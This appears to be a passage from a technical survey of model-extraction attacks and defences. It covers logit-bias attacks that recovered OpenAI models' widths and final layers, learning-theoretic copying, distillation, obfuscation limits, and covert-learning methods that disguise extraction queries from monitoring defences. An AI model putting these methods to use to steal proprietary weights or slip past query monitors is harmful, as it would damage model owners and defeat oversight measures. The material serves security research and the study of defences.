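The third list is twice the first minus the second, and every later list will also be a combination of the first two. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore conclude that the width is 2.

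The first two lists also give the last layer, W, up to a linear change. Written as columns, they form the product WG, where the columns of G are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G and can't separate it from W, because an owner could change W and adjust the earlier layers to compensate without changing any logit.

In a real model, rounding keeps the lists from being exact combinations of one another, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how far the data extend along each. The width is the number of directions along which the data extend well beyond the rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the extent dropped sharply after 2,047 directions. The method was off by at most one for five of the six open models tested. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively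 uses only 757 dimensions.

No production interface returned all the logits, so the attackers used logit bias to obtain them. OpenAI's interface returned the five highest log-probabilities. Adding a large bias to four tokens puts them in the top five with the token that was already the most likely, which serves as a reference. Suppose a token with a bias of 20 has a log-probability of −0.5, and the reference has −12.5. The difference is 12, and subtracting the bias shows that the token's logit is 8 below the reference's. Each query gives four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the model's width, an attacker can use a subset with slightly more tokens than the width.

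Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

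OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage. After they aligned the recovered layers with the true weights using the best-fitting linear transformation, the typical error was below 0.001.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it as well, because the rest of the model is nonlinear.

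They did suggest a way to remove the unknown linear change. Owners often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and normally only one linear change would turn the recovered matrix into numbers that such a format can represent. Finding that change is NP-hard in general, and similar problems underlie a class of public-key cryptosystems, but it may still be easy for the weights of an actual model.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which would suggest a width in that range. They guessed 4,096 instead, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider. Their figure is an inference, whereas OpenAI confirmed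 the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the subspace to reconstruct later outputs with fewer queries. In the example with four tokens, an attacker who knows the subspace can calculate the last two logits from the first two. For a model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000, about 4,000 log-probabilities are enough to reconstruct a full output. The subspace also identifies the model, because even neighbouring training checkpoints have different subspaces. Customers can therefore use it to detect unannounced updates.

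After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. With these, an attacker can find another token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token.

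### Estimating the width from restricted answers

Without logit bias, an attacker can't request a particular token's score and sees it only when the model happens to output that token. Ellis and colleagues sample the next token after each of thousands of prompts, up to a million times per prompt, until the same large set of tokens has appeared after most of the prompts. They use meaningless prompts and a high temperature to get a wider range of tokens. The log-probabilities then form a table with few gaps, and its rank gives the model's width as before.

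In tests on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method found the exact width of four and came within 10% for 12. Its average error was 23%. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest budget was too small to reveal the full width. The median attack used about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the attack with logit bias needs, and would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The method requires an interface that returns log-probabilities.

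Response times give a rough idea of the rest of the architecture. For long prompts, the time to the first output token grows with the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. For models with at least three billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues used this relationship to estimate the number of layers and parameters with an average error of about 53%.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) finds that the order of the tokens, without their scores, can also reveal the model's width. Token order is a poor way to recover the weights, because a near-perfect estimate of them might take exponentially many samples. All these follow-ups recover less than the 2024 attack did.

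### Learning the function instead of the weights

An attacker who wants a language model's behaviour doesn't need its weights, and can instead try to learn the probability distribution the model defines over sequences of tokens. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) does this with conditional queries, in which the learner submits any beginning of a text and receives a random continuation.

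The theorem assumes that the distribution has low rank. One example is a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model. It moves randomly between a few hidden states and outputs tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. With two states, the beginning of a text affects the continuation only through the probability that the model is in the first state. Suppose this probability is 1 after one beginning, 0 after a second and 0.3 after a third. The probability of any continuation after the third beginning is then 0.3 times its probability after the first plus 0.7 times its probability after the second. The table of these continuation probabilities, with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation, therefore has rank at most 2.

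For a distribution of rank S, the learner finds, at each position, up to S beginnings whose rows combine to give all the other rows. It also learns how the combination changes when the text grows by one token, which lets it generate new text. Small errors would normally grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the learner corrects its estimate after every token by solving an optimisation problem. Liu and Moitra prove that the running time and number of queries are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the learned distribution gives every event a probability within η of the true one.

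Hidden Markov models are too simple to write meaningful prose, so little about current models follows from this theorem. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) identifies a more realistic structure by replacing probabilities with their logarithms. Each row of the table again corresponds to a beginning h, each column corresponds to a further piece of text f and a next token z, and the entry is the logit of z after h followed by f. If f is empty, the rank can't exceed the model's width, for the reason that Carlini and colleagues exploited, but the architecture doesn't guarantee a low rank for longer f.

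They measured parts of this table with up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 further pieces of text, for a wide range of open models. Low-rank tables approximated all of these parts well, and almost equally well at every size. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early. It let them continue a prompt without submitting that prompt to the model while generating the text. They wrote the prompt's row as a combination of the rows of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, queried the model only on those prompts, and combined the answers into a coherent continuation.

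Low logit rank does not make a model learnable from random samples, since even a model of logit rank 2 can produce the examples of parity with noise. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore lets the learner submit any sequence of tokens and receive the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a table of rank d approximates the model's logits well enough, the learner produces, in polynomial time, a program that generates text from nearly the same distribution as the model. The learner is not guaranteed to recover the owner's weights.

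The theorem is consistent with the hardness results. A model that outputs random bits followed by a pseudorandom function of those bits can't have low logit rank, because if it did, the learner would break the function.

The measured structure is much weaker than the theorem requires. For OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues found that the average error falls roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so multiplying the rank by 1,000 only halves the error. The theorem requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for a large constant C, and even C = 1 would mean a thousandfold reduction. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the models they measured. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a model of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories.

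Commercial interfaces also return less than this learner needs. An interface that returns 20 log-probabilities per position leaves out most of the vocabulary. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the 20 most likely tokens in a small mathematics model had 82% of the probability on average. An attacker can't work out from those 20 values alone how the other 18% is divided among more than 150,000 tokens, even with unlimited computing power.

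Liu and Moitra's conditional queries need only sampled text, but the learner must be able to choose every token before the continuation. Anthropic's interface does not allow this for some Claude models. It returns an error if a user supplies the beginning of the model's reply and asks the model to continue it.

### Distillation

Distillation is a less ambitious way to copy behaviour. A new model, the student, is trained on the original's answers. The student can have a different architecture, and the goal is for it to do well on chosen tasks, not to match the original on every input.

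In May 2026, Nie and colleagues compared what a student model learns from different kinds of answers from a teacher model. The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, after extra training on school mathematics problems had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same model without the extra training. The table shows how much of the teacher's gain they acquired.

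| What the student learned from | Share of the gain | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the most likely tokens | 12% | about 9% |
| Scores of all tokens | 56% | about 27% |
| Worked solutions written by the teacher | 96% | about 43% |

The student that saw every score closed 99% of the gap to the teacher on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, but it learned only about half of the skill. A student learned much more from the written solutions, which contained no scores. A student built from a different starting model might have learned less, and the experiment covered only one narrow skill of a small teacher. But distillation from written answers needs only the text that every language model returns, so an owner can't prevent it by removing access to log-probabilities and logit bias.

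## Can a model owner prove that the weights stay secret?

Every answer to a query reveals something about the function, so the most an owner can guarantee is that users learn nothing beyond what the answers imply. The precise definition compares the real service with an ideal one, a sealed box that returns f(x) for any input x and reveals nothing else. The real service keeps the weights secret if anything a user can efficiently work out from it could also be efficiently worked out from the sealed box.

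A service fails this test if, for example, its response times reveal the number of layers, or if someone can copy the weights from its server. But the test doesn't limit what users can work out from the answers. If an efficient attack can compute the weights from the answers, users can obtain them even from a service that passes the test perfectly.

### Sealed boxes and obfuscated programs

Obfuscation is a more ambitious goal. The owner gives users the program itself, rewritten so that it reveals no more than a sealed box would. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, give the standard definition. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient program A there must be an efficient program S such that

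|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|),

where α is negligible. A reads the obfuscated circuit, while S knows only the size of C and can query it. Each outputs one bit, such as a guess at whether a certain weight is positive.

If an algorithm can exactly learn a class of functions from queries, the class is trivial to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues point out that the obfuscator can run the learning algorithm on the original circuit and publish the result. Anyone with query access could have produced the same result, so publishing it reveals nothing new. For the network 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the obfuscated version could be 6·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). This satisfies the definition of obfuscation but hides only how the owner scaled the first neuron.

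Like obfuscation, secure hardware cannot keep the weights of a learnable network secret from a user who may query it freely. Even if the hardware is perfect and the user can only query the network, those queries are enough to recover the weights.

For functions that are hard to learn, allowing only queries can keep more secret than publishing a program in any form. Barak and colleagues prove this with a pair of programs, C and D. C returns a secret string β on one secret input α, and zeros on all other inputs. D takes a program as its input and returns 1 if that program outputs β when run on α. Someone who can only query C and D has to guess one of the secret strings to get a nonzero answer, which is practically impossible if they are 128 bits long. But someone who holds both programs can feed C to D and get a 1, however well the owner has disguised them. If the owner had replaced C with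 a program that always returns zeros, D would almost certainly return 0, so having the programs reveals a difference that queries would not.

Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one. Assuming one-way functions exist, they construct a family of circuits whose source code can be reconstructed from any equivalent circuit, but not by any efficient user who can only make queries. If factoring is hard, the family can consist of TC0 circuits, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make general obfuscation possible.

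### A minimum number of queries

A counting argument guarantees a minimum number of queries for recovering the weights, without any cryptographic assumption. Suppose there are N possible combinations of weights, each giving a different function, and each query has A possible answers. After q queries, an attacker has seen one of at most A^q sequences of answers, even if they chose each query based on earlier answers. Their guess depends only on that sequence, so it can be right for at most A^q combinations of weights. Certain recovery therefore takes at least log N / log A queries. If all combinations are equally likely, an attacker who makes q queries succeeds with probability at most A^q/N.

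The SwiGLU Transformer block that Zheng and colleagues attacked has 1,049,088 parameters, which hold 16,785,408 bits at 16 bits each. If each query returns 256 numbers of 16 bits, or at most 4,096 bits of information, recovery takes at least 4,098 queries. Their attack used about 65 times as many. With 4,097 queries, the chance of recovering uniformly random parameters would be at most 2^−4096. Recovering a classifier with 1.2 million 32-bit weights takes at least 11.6 million queries if it returns only one of ten labels, because each label carries at most 3.32 bits.

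These figures assume that the weights are arbitrary and that each one changes the function. Symmetries lower the minimum slightly: an attacker who doesn't need the order of the block's 1,024 feed-forward neurons saves about two queries. Knowledge of the training process can lower it much further. If an attacker knew the training code and data and lacked only a 64-bit random seed, a single 4,096-bit answer might be enough to identify the weights. The bound covers only queries, not computation, and finding the right seed could still require training 2^64 networks.

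Recovering the weights exactly may take far more queries than the minimum, as it does for networks made of narrow bumps. An attacker who wants only an approximate copy may need far fewer.

### Defences that watch the queries

Many proposed defences look for suspicious patterns in a user's queries. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, calls such a defence complete if honest users can query the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can reverse-engineer the model.

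A defence with both properties can provably protect some models. Suppose honest users submit inputs from a known distribution, and the defence ensures that nobody gets anything more useful than random examples from that distribution. An attacker could then copy the model only by learning it from random examples. The model is safe if this is hard for a typical model of its class, as lattice assumptions imply for some specially built networks.

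However, a defence can only check whether queries look random, and an attacker may know a secret that gives random-looking queries a useful structure. Karchmer used this to prove that, if learning parity with noise (LPN) is subexponentially hard, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for small decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and gives a label at the end of each path. On binary inputs, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute any such tree, using one neuron per path, so the theorem also rules out an efficient defence of this kind that works for all such networks.

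The attack comes from covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer developed for a different purpose in *Covert Learning* (2021). They imagine a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity while everyone else in the laboratory can watch her experiments. An observer should learn no more from her queries and their answers than from random examples. Formally, an efficient simulator that has only random examples must be able to produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one.

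The simplest version of the attack uses parity functions. Suppose a model computes x₂ XOR x₅ on five-bit inputs, and an attacker wants to know whether it uses the second bit. Querying 01000 directly might give the attack away. Instead, the attacker starts with two random strings it has already submitted, 10011 and 01101, which received the labels 1 and 0. It XORs the strings to get 11110, flips a random bit (here the third) to get 11010, then XORs the result with 01000 and submits 10010. The model returns 0. XORing this answer with the two earlier labels gives 0 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 1, so the function uses the second bit.

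With n-bit inputs, the attacker starts with n random strings, secretly picks about √n of them, and flips about √n bits of their XOR to make the hidden query. An observer who could distinguish this query from a random string would break LPN. Without the flips, the observer could guess which query was the hidden one, use Gaussian elimination to find the combination of earlier strings that produced it, and notice that the combination contained unusually few strings.

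The decoded answer is wrong if an odd number of flips fall on bits that the parity uses. Canetti and Karchmer consider parities of about √n bits whose labels are also noisy. The decoded answer is then right only slightly more than half the time, so the attacker repeats each query with fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

For decision trees, Canetti and Karchmer use the fact that a weighted sum of parities on few bits approximates any small tree. They find these parities by masking the queries of the older Goldreich-Levin algorithm. Here the mask flips each bit with probability 1/8, which multiplies the model's apparent correlation with a parity of d bits by (3/4)^d. For 10 bits, 5.6% of the correlation remains, and for 100 bits, less than a trillionth remains. The method therefore finds only parities of about log n bits, but these are enough for small trees. It returns a program that predicts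 the tree's labels on uniformly random inputs, not the tree itself.

A complete defence must serve honest users who submit uniformly random inputs. It must therefore also serve this attacker, because distinguishing the attacker's queries from random inputs would mean breaking LPN. Checking whether queries depend on earlier answers doesn't help either, because the attacker can choose all the queries in advance.

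The theorem doesn't rule out every useful monitor. Honest users of an image classifier submit photographs, not random bits. Karchmer extended covert learning to some other distributions with independent input bits, but only for functions that depend on about log n bits. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so a monitor might be able to reject the strange images that existing attacks on ReLU networks use. Nobody has proved that such a monitor would stop an attacker who made the queries look like photographs.

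Attackers can also use several accounts. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) includes a simple case in which an observer sees one of the learner's two sources of information. If the observer sees 90 independent examples of a parity on 100 bits, about a thousand candidates remain, and the observer has about one chance in a thousand of guessing the right one. The learner can find it with at most about 2,000 private queries, each asking for an average over all inputs. The learner's protection from the observer doesn't depend on any problem being computationally hard.

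### Rounding and noise

Rounding reduces the information in each answer. If the SwiGLU block returned 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the minimum number of queries would rise from 4,098 to 8,196, but honest users would also lose precision. No theorem shows that recovering the weights from rounded answers is computationally hard for ordinary networks, and attacks have succeeded on small networks that return only a label.

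Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, derive a limit on how well an attacker can undo changes to a classifier's answers. Let Y be the m true numbers behind the answers, Ŷ the altered numbers, and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction. The expected squared error satisfies

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (m/2πe) · exp(2h(Y|Ŷ)/m),

where h(Y|Ŷ) is the entropy of the true numbers given the altered ones, a measure of the attacker's remaining uncertainty. If rounding leaves one number equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 0.01, the entropy is ln 0.01. The typical error is then at least 0.0024, whatever method the attacker uses.

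The bound is much weaker when an attacker knows the architecture, because the answers are then related. Suppose f(x) = ax and the service rounds to two decimal places. A query at x = 1,000 determines a to within 0.000005, which makes the true answer at x = 1 almost certain. More generally, if an attacker receives more numbers than the network has weights, the weights determine all the true answers, so their joint entropy is minus infinity and the bound is zero. The theorem's bound is useful only when the answers are jointly uncertain, and the theorem doesn't show that a network's answers stay uncertain.

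Tang and colleagues also limit the harm to honest users by never changing the most likely class and by keeping the total change to the class probabilities below a chosen threshold. Users who need only the label are unaffected, but those who rely on the probabilities get less accurate ones. An attacker can still use a label-only attack, so the defence can't protect the model better than returning only labels would.

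Fresh random noise is weaker still, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces the noise from 0.01 to 0.0001. The owner could instead add the same error each time a user repeats a query, but the service would then compute a different function, which an attacker could try to learn.

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, measure a defence by comparing how many answers an attacker needs to steal a model with how many samples of natural data it takes to build one, as the permitted error shrinks to zero. For example, a few exact answers determine a linear function, while learning it from noisy natural data takes more and more samples as the permitted error shrinks. They compare only defences that distort the answers equally on average, and find that an effective defence must tailor its errors to the queries and to the attacker's learning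 method.

An owner who distorts a model's answers enough to mislead attackers may mislead honest users in the same way. If the owner adds 0.1x to every answer of f(x) = x, an attacker recovers a slope of 1.1 instead of 1. But honest users also get answers with a slope of 1.1, so the attacker's copy works as well as the service.

### Query limits and keyed components

Of these defences, only a query limit can be proved to work directly from the counting bound. If users of the Transformer block could make only 4,000 queries in total, they would have almost no chance of recovering arbitrary weights, even with unlimited computing power. The limit has to cover all users together because attackers can pool their answers. Few services could operate under such a limit, and it wouldn't prevent approximate copying.

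Other methods restrict access less. *QUEEN* (2024) limits how many unaltered answers the service gives to queries in sensitive parts of the input space. For a given learning algorithm, it bounds the accuracy of a copy in terms of that number. Honest users who need many answers in those parts also get altered ones.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a defense that keeps every answer accurate but makes users solve a computational puzzle before they can read it. The puzzles get harder as the estimated information an account has obtained grows. This can multiply an attacker's computation by up to 100, while honest users need at most about twice as much. The extra computation may deter an attacker, but a polynomial-time attack remains polynomial-time, and dividing the queries among many accounts weakens the defense.

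An owner could also use digital signatures, as Angluin and Kharitonov did to make queries useless. For example, a medical classifier might accept only images signed by approved scanners. If nobody can forge a signature or make a scanner sign a chosen image, an attacker gets only ordinary scans and their labels. But honest users can no longer submit images from other sources. The attacker can still train a copy on the signed examples, so the proof applies only to models that are hard to learn from such examples.

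A secure keyed component does little harm to honest users if it changes the output only slightly, but it does not protect the trained weights around it.

### Must a useful model be learnable?

Ozer and Yun argue that copying a model is inevitable with unlimited queries because the model is learnable. Its owner trained it on examples using an efficient method, so an attacker with similar inputs can have the service label them and run the same method. They count this as stealing only if it takes far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train from scratch. Wang and colleagues report that this is possible for text classifiers based on language models such as BERT. When the classifier had no defence, they could build a copy of similar accuracy with 5% as many queries as the original had training examples.

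Even an approximate copy can be harmful. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack whose copies were only about 80% accurate but still let the attacker craft inputs likely to fool the original.

However, the argument doesn't cover models trained on private data or on intermediate steps that the interface never shows. A model can also be useful without anyone having trained it on examples. Barak and colleagues imagine someone who discovers a fast factoring algorithm and wants to sell programs that use it without revealing the algorithm. Anyone can produce examples of factoring without the program by multiplying two random primes. If such examples were enough to learn to factor, factoring would already be easy. So if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, it is useful but can't be learned from random examples.

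A model that is hard to learn can still be easy for someone who obtains it to analyse. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, 2025) study whether someone with a full description of a model can detect that a given input triggers a backdoor, a hidden change in the model's behaviour. They prove that efficient learning from random examples makes efficient detection possible, but that the converse is false. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, detection takes no longer than evaluating a tree once, although no efficient method is known for learning such trees from random examples. For general polynomial-size circuits, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that efficient detection is impossible.

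Learnability through training also means only that a network's outputs can be predicted, not that its exact weights can be recovered. If an owner added the network of narrow bumps to a trained classifier, the classifier would remain useful and easy to copy approximately, but its exact weights would be infeasible to recover. This would protect only the weights that hardly affect the classifier's behaviour. To protect the weights that make the classifier useful, the owner would have to show that the trained function is hard to learn.
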